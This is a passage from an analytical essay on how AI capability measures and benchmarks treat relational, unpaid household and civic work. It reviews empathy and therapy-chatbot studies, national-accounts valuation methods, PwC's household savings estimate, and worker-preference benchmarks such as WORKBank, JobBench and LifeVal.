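The strongest evidence that AI can do relational work comes from written replies. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions posted on Reddit. Health professionals who didn't know which was which preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6 percent of comparisons. They rated 45.1 percent of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6 percent of the doctors'.

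The chatbot was an early model, and newer ones write better. However, the doctors were volunteers replying in their spare time, and their replies averaged about 50 words, compared with the chatbot's 200. The raters were not the patients, so the result shows that the replies seemed kind to a reader, but not whether the patients felt understood.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, asked the people who received the replies. Participants described a difficult situation and got a response written by either a person or an AI system. Separately, the researchers varied whether they said it came from a person or from AI. In simplified form, the rating is

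$$\text{feeling heard} = a + b\,W + c\,L$$

where $W$ is 1 if AI wrote the reply and $L$ is 1 if the participant believes that AI wrote it. The researchers found that $b$ was positive and $c$ negative. People felt more heard by what the AI system wrote, but less heard when they were told that it came from AI.

This design tests two of the claims separately, and both can be true. A positive $b$ is evidence that AI can do at least the written part of relational work, and a negative $c$ is evidence that some of the value depends on a human doing it. The experiment also weakens the claim that nobody can score such work, since the participants scored it.

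Rubin and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the label more closely, in nine experiments with more than 6,000 people. Participants rated AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive when they thought a person had sent them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. Participants also rated a reply lower if they suspected that a person had used AI to help write it. People may want someone to have given them time and attention, and good wording alone isn't proof of that. The effect might also be partly prejudice against machines, which could fade as people get used to them.

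Therapy is a harder test, because the outcome is whether people get better. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to four weeks with Therabot, an AI therapy chatbot, or to a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 percent among the depressed users, and the chatbot group improved more than the waiting group. The users knew they were talking to a program, yet they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients in other studies rate theirs with human therapists.

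A human therapist doesn't seem to be essential for relieving symptoms. But the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it supports the argument that the chatbot is better than nothing and can't show whether it matches a good therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations in case a user was in danger, and their time belongs in any estimate of what the chatbot saves.

Results for companionship are more mixed. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but they measured this over days at most. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed nearly 1,000 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier at the end and spent less time with other people. The researchers didn't control how much each person used the chatbot, so loneliness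 may have caused the heavy use, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

All of this evidence concerns text or voice, and none of it tests whether a machine can hold someone's hand or notice over several weeks that he has stopped eating. Experiments with replies from strangers are also a poor guide to long relationships. A widow who wants company from someone who knew her husband, for example, wants more than a better-worded message.

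Given the two effects in Yin and colleagues' experiment, people should feel most heard when AI writes a message and they believe a person wrote it. A home care company could exploit this by having AI write to lonely clients under their carers' names. The company would score well on a survey of whether clients felt heard, at least until they found out that AI had written the messages.

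## National accounts and time diaries: the size of unpaid and civic work

Payroll records omit the time a home care worker spends finishing a conversation after she logs out, as well as the care a daughter provides once the worker leaves. Statisticians measure such unpaid work by asking people how they spent their day. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta et al., 2023) notes that working-age adults often spend about as much time on unpaid work at home as on paid work. A measure of AI capability based only on wages could therefore leave out close to half of the hours people work.

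### Reid's test and Waring's critique

The third-person test comes from the American economist Margaret Reid's *Economics of Household Production* (1934). It counts an activity as work if a household could hire somebody else to do it, which distinguishes cooking dinner from eating it.

Most housework and childcare pass the test, but national accountants leave them out of GDP, mainly because the income is notional and would obscure the flows that policymakers watch. According to E-International Relations, the experts who prepared the 1993 edition of the System of National Accounts (SNA) discussed the boundary several times from the early 1980s on but changed very little. They did state explicitly, for the first time, that housework was excluded.

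Marilyn Waring, a former member of New Zealand's parliament, compared two people in *If Women Counted* (1988). Tendai, a girl in rural Zimbabwe, gets up at four in the morning to fetch water and then works until nightfall. Ben, an American serviceman, sits in an underground bunker waiting for an order to fire nuclear missiles. National accounting rules classed Ben as productive and Tendai as unoccupied. Waring argued that governments neglect the people whose work they don't count, most of whom are women.

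The 1993 rules met a small part of Waring's complaint. They treat carrying water as production because water is a good, so some of Tendai's morning would now count, though cooking with the water still would not. A later United Nations paper concedes her larger point, that leaving out unpaid household work may bias policy in favour of the paid economy.

### What the 2025 revision changed

The 2025 revision of the SNA leaves unpaid household services outside GDP. It adds chapters on wellbeing and sustainability, one of which recommends that countries publish extended accounts of unpaid household work, in money and in physical units such as hours. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023), which set out the changes in advance, the revision also makes net domestic product the preferred measure of economic growth. Net domestic product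 subtracts the wearing out of equipment and the depletion of natural resources, but like GDP it excludes unpaid household work.

The United Nations can't enforce its standard and accepts that many countries won't be able to produce the extended accounts. Payne and Zwijnenburg (2024), in *Unpaid Household Service work in the 2025 SNA*, expected countries to start adopting the new edition between about 2028 and 2030.

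The revision also makes no conceptual change to how free digital products such as Facebook and TikTok are treated, though it recommends supplementary tables for them. This matters for AI because new technology often moves work from the market into the home, as *Time-use and economic activity* (2025) points out in criticising the revision. Suppose a couple used to pay an accountant $300 to prepare their tax return, and now do it themselves in an evening with a free chatbot. GDP is about $300 lower, though the return still gets done. An extended account would at least show where the work had gone. Payne and Zwijnenburg's guidance discusses this kind of "digital DIY", though they expect it to need further study.

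### What a time diary records

An extended account starts with hours, which usually come from time diaries. In the American Time Use Survey, for example, one person per household recounts the previous day, starting at 4 a.m., including what they did, for how long, where and with whom. People remember yesterday much better than they can estimate their hours of housework in a typical week.

Diaries have more trouble with things people do at the same time. If a father spends an hour cooking while his two-year-old plays on the kitchen floor, he will probably record an hour of cooking. But he couldn't have left the house without a babysitter. Payne and Zwijnenburg therefore recommend separating active care, such as feeding or bathing a child, from supervisory care, which means being on hand. Counting only active care can leave out much of what parents do.

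Their guidance counts a second, simultaneous activity as extra output only if the household would normally have to buy a separate service to replace it. At $15 an hour for a cook and $16 for a babysitter, the father's hour of cooking while minding a child would be worth $31. If one nanny could do both jobs, it might be worth only $16. They leave the question of exactly when to count the second activity for further work.

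Diaries also record care across households. If a woman nurses her father, who lives across town, the national accounts place them in separate households, but a time-use survey may still record her hours as care for family.

### Two prices for an hour of childcare

Statisticians who want a money value then have to choose a wage. The replacement cost method uses what the household would pay somebody else to do the work. The opportunity cost method uses what the person could have earned in that time. If $h_j$ is the time spent on activity $j$,

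$$V_{\text{replacement}} = \sum_j h_j\, w_j, \qquad V_{\text{opportunity}} = w_{\text{own}} \sum_j h_j$$

where $w_j$ is the market wage for that activity and $w_{\text{own}}$ is the person's own wage.

Suppose a lawyer who earns $120 an hour leaves work early and looks after her son for an hour. That hour is worth $16 by replacement cost, which is what a childcare worker would have charged, and $120 by opportunity cost, which is the pay she gave up. If a cashier who earns $15 an hour does the same for his daughter, his hour is worth $16 by replacement cost and $15 by opportunity cost. Opportunity cost therefore makes the lawyer's hour worth eight times as much as the cashier's, although both parents provided an hour of childcare.

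Opportunity cost is a sensible measure of how much income the lawyer's family gives up when she comes home. But it assumes that she could have worked that hour for extra pay, and a salaried lawyer often can't. There is also no obvious wage to use for a retired grandmother. Replacement cost avoids these problems by assuming that the hired worker and the parent are interchangeable. But either may do the work better, since a professional cook is probably faster than the father, and a childcare worker doesn't know the boy as well as his mother does.

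Replacement cost can also use a general wage or a specialist one. The general approach would value everything the lawyer does at home at a housekeeper's wage, whereas the specialist approach would value her childcare at a nanny's wage, her cooking at a cook's and her driving at a driver's. Payne and Zwijnenburg recommend using specialist wages cautiously and testing how much they change the result, so that the choice of wage doesn't inflate the total. They use market wages to make the figures comparable with the rest of the accounts.

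### Official estimates

The UK's Office for National Statistics valued unpaid household work at £1.24 trillion in 2016, equal to 63 percent of GDP. US household production in 2024 was 16 percent of an extended GDP that includes it, or about 19 percent of ordinary GDP.

Much of the threefold gap between the British and American estimates of what households do for themselves is probably due to method. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has traditionally multiplied hours of household work by the low pay of general domestic workers. The British statisticians mostly valued what households produced, such as meals, laundry and hours of childcare, at market prices, then subtracted the cost of ingredients and other inputs. They also included journeys people make in their own cars, valued at what it would cost to buy the transport.

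The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in 2018 that people worldwide do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, including housework, which is equivalent to two billion people working eight hours a day. The estimate uses time-use surveys from 64 countries, and some of the surveys are many years old. The ILO valued the work at each country's minimum wage, for a total of $11 trillion a year, or 9 percent of world GDP. That is about $2 an hour. The percentage is low because the wages are low, so it shouldn't be compared with the British one.

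Hours are easier to compare, and they differ greatly between women and men. The ILO estimated that women did 76 percent of unpaid care, averaging 4 hours 25 minutes a day, compared with 1 hour 23 minutes for men. In UK time diaries from 2014 and 2015, women averaged 26 hours a week and men 16. A measure of AI that omits unpaid work therefore omits more of women's work than of men's.

### Volunteers, jurors and public meetings

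AmeriCorps, the US government's volunteering agency, and the Census Bureau found that 75.7 million Americans volunteered through an organisation in the year to September 2023. They gave nearly 5 billion hours, worth $167 billion at a standard rate of $33.49 an hour. The rate is based on average private-sector pay and applies to all the work, so an hour stacking tins at a food bank is valued the same as an hour doing its accounts.

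The $167 billion excludes informal help, such as shopping for a neighbour with a broken leg, although more than half of Americans said they had helped a neighbour in this kind of way. National accounts have a similar gap. The draft labour chapter of the new United Nations standard leaves services that volunteers provide directly to other households outside the production boundary. A food bank is inside the boundary, but statisticians value its free services at the cost of providing them, which leaves out the volunteers' unpaid labour. Surveys can also miss short or occasional work. A one-day diary will catch few of the people who attend a monthly residents' meeting.

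Some civic work can't sensibly have a market price, however well a survey records it. Jury service in a US federal court pays $50 a day, or $6.25 an hour for an eight-hour day, which is less than the federal minimum wage. The law sets this rate and the juror can't turn down the job, so it isn't a price in the usual sense. She also can't send somebody else in her place, so jury service seems to fail Reid's test, although almost nobody would call it leisure. A court could replace the jury with a salaried judge, and some do, but the defendant would get a different kind of trial.

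A public meeting has the same difficulty. A landlord could pay 50 people to sit in the hall and object to a new bus lane, but the council would learn nothing about what residents think. Measured by opportunity cost, two hours at a meeting are worth $1,500 for 50 tenants who earn $15 an hour and $4,800 for 20 lawyers who earn $120 an hour. A council that used these figures to decide whom to listen to would be weighting people's views by their pay.

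Hours saved are also a poor measure of AI's benefit here. A chatbot can write a resident's objection to the council in a minute instead of an hour, which helps someone who finds writing hard. But the time a resident spends on a letter also shows the council how much they care, and saving that time weakens the signal.

### Free software with two very different values

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, copy and change. Volunteers write some of it and companies pay their staff to write much of the rest, but the product usually has no price. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates what open-source software is worth to firms.

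They calculated two values, which Heise's *Harvard study* explains. The supply-side value is what it would cost to write the most widely used programs again, once. The demand-side value is what it would cost if each company that uses a program had to develop it for itself. With $c_k$ as the cost of writing program $k$, and $n_k$ as the number of firms that use it, a simplified version is

$$V_{\text{supply}} = \sum_k c_k, \qquad V_{\text{demand}} = \sum_k n_k\, c_k$$

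If a program costs $100,000 to write and 5,000 firms use it, the first value is $100,000 and the second is $500 million.

*The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) estimates the supply-side value of the programs it covers at $4.15 billion and the demand-side value at $8.8 trillion, about 2,000 times as much. The demand-side estimate ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, depending on the wage assumed for the programmers. The paper also estimates that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software than they do now if open-source software didn't exist.

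The $8.8 trillion is probably much more than firms would pay. If a popular program disappeared, somebody would rewrite it and sell copies. Few companies would write their own, and some would do without it. But $4.15 billion is too low as a measure of the software's worth, because it doesn't reflect how many people use the software.

About 3,000 programmers, or 5 percent of those in the study, wrote code that accounted for 96 percent of the demand-side value. A benchmark that weights software jobs by their payouts, as SWE-Lancer does, would give no weight to an unpaid repair by one of them, even if thousands of companies depended on it. The same repair might count for $500 if it were a job on a freelance site for a program with one user.

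### How much housework experts expected machines to do

Lehdonvirta and colleagues forecast the automation of domestic work, as others had done for jobs. They asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan to estimate how much of the time spent on each of 17 domestic tasks could be automated. Their average estimate for ten years ahead was 39 percent. Grocery shopping was highest, at 59 percent, and physical childcare, such as feeding and bathing a child, was lowest, at 21 percent.

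The 39 percent is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show how much time a particular family would save. If a couple spends 5 hours a week on grocery shopping and 25 on physical childcare, the experts' figures imply they would save about 8 of those 30 hours, or 27 percent. A childless couple would probably spend far fewer hours on unpaid work and save a larger share of them.

The study appeared in February 2023, and the experts almost certainly answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They may have underestimated how soon software could plan a week's meals or help with homework, neither of which requires a robot. Their answers also varied with their backgrounds. Japanese male experts were notably pessimistic about domestic automation, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues link to how little housework men do in Japan. If that explanation is right, the forecasts partly reflect the experts'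 own experience of housework. The experts estimated only what would be technically possible, so their figures don't show whether parents would want a machine to bathe their children.

### The $330 billion estimate

PwC's *The $330 billion opportunity* (2026) puts a dollar value on these forecasts. The accountancy and consulting firm, which produced the report with a sponsor's backing, estimates that AI assistants could give American households up to $330 billion a year in saved time and avoided costs, such as late fees. PwC says this sum is not an addition to GDP.

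The calculation, slightly rearranged, is

$$\text{total} = \big[(\text{hours saved} \times \text{wage}) + \text{costs avoided}\big] \times r \times \text{people} \times \text{adoption rate}$$

where $r$, the "realization factor", is the share of the benefit that PwC treats as economically useful. PwC assumes that an adult does about four hours of unpaid work a day, that AI saves 18 to 42 percent of it depending on the activity, that $r$ is 27 percent, and that 40 percent of people adopt the tools. It values time at average wages.

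A rough calculation shows how this adds up to hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who saves a quarter of four hours a day saves 365 hours a year, worth $10,950 at $30 an hour. Multiplying that by 27 percent gives about $2,960. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so if 40 percent of them adopt the tools, the total is about $313 billion, excluding any avoided late fees.

Most of these assumptions are weak. The adoption rate is a projection for 2031, although PwC describes the estimate as grounded in what AI can do today. PwC puts current adoption at 11 percent, and using that rate would reduce the total to about $91 billion. The average American wage is about twice what childcare workers earn, so using their pay would roughly halve the value of the hours.

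The time savings come from the study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, in which experts forecast the effects of automation in general on tasks such as cooking and washing clothes. PwC applies them to assistants that plan, remind and advise. It estimates that AI would save about 30 percent of the 101 minutes a day that the average American spends on household chores. This saving accounts for $162 billion, almost half of the total. An assistant can suggest a meal and order missing ingredients, but somebody still has to cook and wash up. Better planning alone could save that much time only if people spent at least half an hour a day on planning.

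The realization factor comes from a study of how clinicians would use time freed up by technology. PwC includes it to be cautious, and without it the total would be about $1.2 trillion. But the factor also gives no value to time spent doing nothing in particular, even though a mother might reasonably think sleep was the best use of a free hour. PwC lowers the factor to 17.5 percent for households without caring duties, whose saved time is more likely to become leisure, and raises it to 33.5 percent for people looking after both children and elderly relatives.

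PwC's formula does not subtract the price of the tools or the time spent checking them. One carer told PwC's interviewers that "you should be checking everything it does". PwC accepts that an assistant that sometimes leaves out a medication change could save no time, because the family would have to keep checking everything.

The two published breakdowns also have different totals. The values by type of housework and care add up to about $327 billion, but the values by type of household add up to about $412 billion. PwC uses one average realization factor for the national total and separate factors for some comparisons between households, but this could explain only a small part of the gap. Even if the household figures use the separate factors, replacing them with the average lowers the $412 billion only to about $400 billion.

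For comparison, a survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues implied that all uses of AI tools, at work and at home, were worth $172 billion a year to American users in March 2026. That estimate has its own problems, but it is at least based on asking people what the tools were worth to them.

PwC deserves credit for trying to value the work at all, and for recording what its dollar figures leave out. Elder care accounts for only $8 billion, but PwC rates its effect on wellbeing highly. It gives the example of an assistant that reminds an old man to take his pills and alerts his family if he forgets. The assistant may save ten minutes a day, but it also keeps his daughter from worrying all afternoon about whether he has taken them.

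### Should unpaid work have a price?

Pricing unpaid work lets us see when somebody has moved a cost instead of saving it. Suppose a hospital saves $4,000 by sending a man home two days early, and his daughter spends 30 hours nursing him. At a care worker's wage of $17 an hour, her time is worth $510, so most of the saving is real. If she is a lawyer who gives up $120 an hour, her time is worth $3,600 and the saving nearly disappears. Without some figure for her time, the hospital's manager has no reason to consider it.

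Waring's critique is also much harder for a finance ministry to ignore when it includes a number, because officials have to explain a statistic like 63 percent of GDP but can dismiss "women do most of the housework" as an old complaint.

Putting a price on unpaid work at home applies the labour market's valuations to it. Replacement cost values an hour of a mother's childcare at a childcare worker's wage, so it includes any pay penalty for care work in that wage. Opportunity cost values women's time below men's wherever women earn less. Both methods also make it natural to think of a parent as a substitute for hired help, which is fair for laundry but much less so for reading a bedtime story.

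Reporting unpaid work in hours avoids using wages to value it, and Payne and Zwijnenburg recommend that countries report hours as well as money. But hours measure effort instead of results. A family that spends six hours washing clothes by hand appears to do more than one that runs a machine and spends an hour hanging them up, though both end up with clean clothes.

Hours are probably the better choice for weighting a measure of AI, since they show where people's time goes without ranking it by pay. But they can't show which work people would like to give up. In the father's diary, half an hour bathing his daughter counts the same as half an hour on hold to the gas company.

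## Surveys of what people want done, and the benchmarks built on them

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked American workers which tasks in their own jobs they would like to give up, and published the answers as a database called WORKBank. Other researchers have since built a benchmark on it. OpenAI and a group of roboticists have run similar surveys to choose tasks that people do at home.

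### What workers told WORKBank

Shao and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025 they recruited workers through LinkedIn, the freelance site Upwork, and Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten respondents, they had 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks.

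Each worker first talked about their job in a short recorded interview. Workers then considered whether they enjoyed the tasks they knew and whether they feared for their jobs, and rated only those tasks. The main question was how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 percent of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation, chosen in 69 percent of the ratings of 3 or more, was to free up time for high-value work. Workers were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 percent of tasks averaged above 3. One respondent wanted AI to take the tedium out of his workflow but to do "no content creation".

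Wages can't show which tasks workers want to give up. A designer earns the same hourly wage for drawing as for filing her expenses, even if she wants to keep the drawing and give up the expenses.

WORKBank's ratings of individual tasks are less reliable than its totals. The researchers collected 7,016 ratings before dropping any occupations, so the remaining 844 tasks have at most about eight each on average. With eight ratings, one worker who answers 5 instead of 3 raises the average by 0.25. Only 13 percent of tasks averaged at least 4 or at most 2, so a slightly different group of respondents could have moved many of the others from wanted to unwanted.

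The researchers also had 52 AI experts judge whether current systems could do each task. What workers wanted correlated only weakly (0.17) with what the experts thought possible. Both groups also rated how much human involvement each task needed, and for 47.5 percent of tasks the workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary.

Shao and colleagues then grouped the tasks by skill. Analysing data ranked high by average wage but much lower by how much human involvement the experts thought it needed, while several interpersonal and organisational skills ranked higher by human involvement than by wage. If the experts were right, a benchmark weighted by wages gives more weight to skills that need less human involvement.

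### Where the start-ups were

Combining the workers' and experts' ratings gives four zones:

| | AI can do it | AI can't do it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green Light" | R&D Opportunity |
| Workers don't want it automated | "Red Light" | Low Priority |

To see where investment was going, Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, with tasks their products might do. They found that 41.0 percent of the matches were in the two zones of tasks that workers didn't want automated, and called this a critical mismatch.

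That description is too strong, because the average number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between zones. If the line between wanted and unwanted tasks is set at 3, about 54 percent of tasks were unwanted, so unwanted tasks attracted less than their share of the matches. Start-ups seem to have paid little attention to workers' wishes rather than worked against them.

The companies were much more clearly concentrated by occupation. The five occupations with the most matches were all in computing or business intelligence. Research papers on AI agents were somewhat better aligned with what workers wanted, since more of them concerned tasks in the R&D Opportunity zone. But the three tasks the papers covered most belonged to computer scientists and programmers, whose work is similar to the researchers' own.

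AI usage also didn't closely match what workers wanted. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for 1.26 percent of Claude.ai usage around the start of 2025. Some of these occupations may employ few people, so the figure doesn't show that their workers were avoiding AI.

### JobBench still uses the wage bill

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned WORKBank into a test for AI agents. Li's team started from the workers' ratings and kept occupations with an average above 3, whereas OpenAI had started GDPval from the industries that contribute most to US GDP. They then ranked the remaining occupations by total wages and chose 35 that combined high desire with high economic exposure. Within each occupation, they kept only duties that workers wanted to delegate, that an agent could do digitally and that someone could evaluate.

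A badly paid or small occupation can therefore be left out, however much its workers want help. The 35 occupations include bookkeepers, lawyers, engineers and customer service representatives. None of the ten occupational groups they come from covers nursing, social work or personal care, and the closest jobs are medical secretaries and health services managers. JobBench leaves out even nurses' paperwork, which GDPval includes.

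Asking workers what they wanted to hand over changed the benchmark tasks. For comparison, Li and colleagues use a GDPval task for reporters, which is to edit an article from a prepared packet of sources. Reporters in WORKBank most wanted to hand over checking facts against reference material, so in JobBench an agent compares water-quality records from several years, finds where readings exceed legal limits, and identifies the communities at greatest risk.

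JobBench has 130 tasks, half of them in an easier set. Each comes with a list of yes-or-no criteria arranged in groups, and a group earns points only if the agent meets every criterion in it. The score for task $t$ is

$$s_t = \frac{\sum_r w_r z_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of group $r$, and $z_r$ is 1 if the agent meets all its criteria and 0 otherwise.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the harder set, at 45.9 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 42.7 percent. No model from a developer other than Anthropic or OpenAI scored above 19 percent. Both companies have since released stronger models.

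GPT-5.5 was ahead of Opus 4.7 on GDPval but behind it on JobBench. This reversal may not mean that Opus is better at the work people want done, because the order of two models on JobBench can depend on the software that runs them. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 38.9 to 36.7 when each ran in its own developer's tool, but Opus led by 36.6 to 33.1 when both ran in a third tool, OpenClaw.

JobBench is more useful than GDPval for showing how much room for improvement remains. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0 percent on GDPval, which leaves little room for higher scores, but less than half that on JobBench. The gap doesn't show that models are worse at the work people want to give up, because JobBench also has messier files and stricter scoring. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easier set, which covers the same occupations. To isolate the effect of workers' wishes, somebody would have to build tasks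 the same way from duties workers want to keep, and compare the scores.

The selection process also leaves out some unmet wishes. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if, between them, the agents had earned more than 90 percent of the groups of criteria at least once. This sensibly removes impossible or badly written criteria, but it would also remove a duty that workers strongly want to hand over if no current agent can do it.

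The JobBench paper presents its approach as enhancing people instead of replacing them, but workers' wishes can't guarantee that. For example, a data entry keyer, one of the occupations JobBench includes, might gladly stop keying data but still want to be employed. Her employer decides what happens to her job once an agent can do the keying. The paper warns against using its scores to decide whether AI can replace workers.

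### LifeVal and the work around care

WORKBank and JobBench cover only paid jobs. In January 2026 Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, said that AI would save people time on chores in ways that traditional economic statistics don't capture. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says AI Will Help Handle Household Chores* (2026), which relays a Financial Times article, he wanted "new ways to measure human value", including domestic labour. He described childcare and chores as "things that need to get done". Critics had accused his department of selective research that supported OpenAI's technology, so a measure of housework from OpenAI needs the same scrutiny.

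On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced LifeVal, a benchmark of everyday tasks that the company had used internally for a year. Its researchers began with two large collections of time diaries, the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study. The diaries alone were not enough to choose the tasks, because people spend much of their day on things like sleeping and eating, which an assistant can't do for them. OpenAI therefore surveyed 3,995 people about what they most wanted a personal AI assistant to help with.

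About 100 users then wrote the tasks, described the personal information they would give the model and set the criteria for a good answer. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that they had to show evidence of expertise, or at least of understanding what a right answer looked like. Someone who proposed a financial planning task, for example, should have worked with a financial adviser for several years. This is better than having engineers guess what a good answer looks like, though it probably favours people who could afford an adviser.

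GPT-6 Astra scored 80 percent overall, compared with 49.3 percent for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026), a Hindi report, gives Astra's scores on five sample tasks:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Finding a new home within a family's budget | 100% |
| Organising volunteers before a flood | 98% |
| Arranging to watch a match remotely with a grandmother | 96.3% |
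| Choosing a kindergarten after a move | 93.1% |
| Planning meals for a parent with diabetes | 90.4% |

These scores average about 96 percent, well above the overall 80 percent, so the model must have done much worse on other tasks. Its scores on those tasks would be more useful to a family deciding what to trust it with.

OpenAI also says it used LifeVal to improve its models as well as to measure them. The rise of about 31 points may reflect a much better assistant, but it may also partly reflect a year of work on these particular tasks. Outsiders can't check how much each contributed because, as IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* notes, OpenAI hasn't released the full set of tasks, the scoring code or the margins of error. GDPval is easier to examine because some of its tasks are public.

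LifeVal includes some tasks that no priced benchmark covers, such as organising neighbours before a flood, which is civic work, and comparing kindergartens, which nobody normally pays a parent to do. It also covers health, household paperwork, shopping and dealing with government offices. If OpenAI uses a test like this to decide what to improve, people's wishes can influence the decision even when no employer would pay to fulfil them.

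LifeVal, however, scores the administration around care rather than the care itself. Playtech's *ChatGPT vrea să îți facă viața mai ușoară* (2026) reports that in the diabetes task, Astra suggested meals, organised the first week and listed questions for the medical team. Somebody still has to cook the meals, and to sit with a man who has eaten white bread for 70 years and persuade him to try something else. Similarly, choosing a kindergarten does not include looking after the child.

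This limit is reasonable for a test of a chatbot, and many families may draw the line in the same place. In the task about the match, the assistant makes the arrangements and leaves the grandchild free to watch with his grandmother. But LifeVal doesn't count the hours a daughter spends washing and feeding her father, so a score of 80 percent doesn't mean that an assistant can do 80 percent of what a carer does.

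Even AI help with administrative tasks may not produce the result a person needs. Thomas, in *ChatGPT peut-il vraiment vous aider au quotidien ?*, points out that a letter that is ready to send doesn't prove that the office received it. Similarly, a list of suitable kindergartens doesn't get a child a place if all of them are full.

### Housework and month-long errands

For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, which started from physical work at home, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, "what do you want robots to do for you?" Respondents used a ten-point scale to rate about 2,000 activities taken from time-use surveys and the how-to site WikiHow. Each activity received 50 ratings, so one unusual respondent affected its average much less than in WORKBank.

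Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest in the survey, and recreation such as playing games scored lowest. The roboticists combined the 909 highest-rated activities with 91 from their own earlier benchmark and built simulated homes, restaurants and offices where a robot could attempt them. The learning algorithms they tested needed a lot of built-in help to complete even single activities, but those results are too old to show what robots can do now.

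BEHAVIOR-1K defines success by the state of objects. For example, dinner is done when the food is cooked and on a plate, and laundry is done when the cloth is folded. This works well for housework, but it would be a poor way to score bathing a child, even if every survey respondent had ranked it first. The child should end up clean without being frightened, and although a simulator could represent cleanliness, fear is much harder to define as the state of an object.

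*VibeLifeBench* (2026), by a studio at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, tests whether an assistant can manage an ongoing task for weeks. It has 200 tasks in ten areas of everyday life, such as planning a family trip, renovating a home or pursuing a dispute with a landlord. Each typically covers about a month of simulated time. The assistant works with imitation banks, airlines, calendars and other services, and about a fifth of the scripted events change something without notifying it.

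In one task, a family is taking the user's parents to Japan for 20 days, and the assistant has to check for problems that nobody tells it about. The mother's passport has too little time left on it, and the father needs a doctor's letter to carry his insulin on board. A flight may later be delayed without notification, and an email asking for a visa fee is a fraud.

The best of seven models scored 32.5 out of 100. The tasks differ from LifeVal's, so the two results don't conflict. An assistant could plan a trip well and still fail to notice three weeks later that the plan no longer works.

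This comes closer than most tests to the noticing that made up much of the nurse's morning on the ward, but it is easier because every change is recorded in some database that the assistant can search. An assistant can also gain points on *VibeLifeBench* by staying silent when nothing needs doing, and lose them by taking a step the user hadn't authorised.

The test's designers wrote its scenarios, so high scores wouldn't show that an assistant does what most people want. Designers can write a test about everyday life without asking the public which tasks they would hand over.

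### Whose wishes count

All these surveys ask the person who would hand over the work. When the work is care, somebody else receives it. Suppose a daughter looks after her elderly father, and each of them rates how much they want a machine to take over four tasks:

| Task | Daughter's rating | Father's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering his prescriptions | 5 | 5 |
| Planning his meals | 5 | 2 |
| Helping him wash | 2 | 5 |
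| Keeping him company in the evening | 4 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 3, a benchmark based on the daughter's wishes would include prescriptions, meals and evening company. One based on her father's would include prescriptions and washing, because he finds it embarrassing to have her wash him. A survey of daughters would therefore give developers a reason to automate the company he wants from her and no reason to work on the washing he would rather have a machine do.

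A two-year-old can't answer a questionnaire, and neither can many people with advanced dementia. Some people who need help washing could answer one but are unlikely to be asked, since they are probably rare on Upwork or Mechanical Turk. OpenAI described LifeVal as shaped by "thousands of ChatGPT users", although press reports call the survey demographically representative. Even a sample that matches the population by age and sex could miss the people who depend most on somebody else's care.

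The same problem arises in paid work. Reporters want to hand over fact-checking, but their readers might prefer that a person did it. A teacher may find school reports a chore, but they may still matter to parents because she wrote them herself. HeadTopics mentions that Marissa Mayer, the former chief executive of Yahoo, was criticised after she described using AI to summarise what makes her daughter special for a school project. A survey of parents might well find that many would like help with such a task, but it wouldn't show whether their children would mind.

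The wording of a question also limits what people can say they want. People asked about robots mention cleaning floors, and people asked about a digital assistant are likely to mention filling in forms. A carer who is asked what she wants AI to do can't answer that she wants a paid week off, or a sister who visits more often. She can only rank things a machine might do for her, and even her top choice may matter less to her than something the question excludes.

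WORKBank's question also assumed that the AI system could do the task completely. Real systems make mistakes, and someone who rates a task 5 on that assumption may not hand it over to a system that fails a tenth of the time. Among the 28 percent of workers who expressed fears or other negative feelings about AI in their daily work, the most common concern was lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not know what AI can do, and that some may hide their real views because they fear for their jobs.

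Stated wishes still have two advantages over wages. A badly paid worker's rating counts as much as a well-paid one's, unless someone then ranks the occupations by total pay, and people can say which work they want to keep. The benchmarks mostly discard answers about what people want to keep, since JobBench drops duties rated 3 or below and BEHAVIOR-1K drops more than half of the activities in its survey. A developer could therefore train a system to do the work people enjoy without lowering its score on either benchmark.

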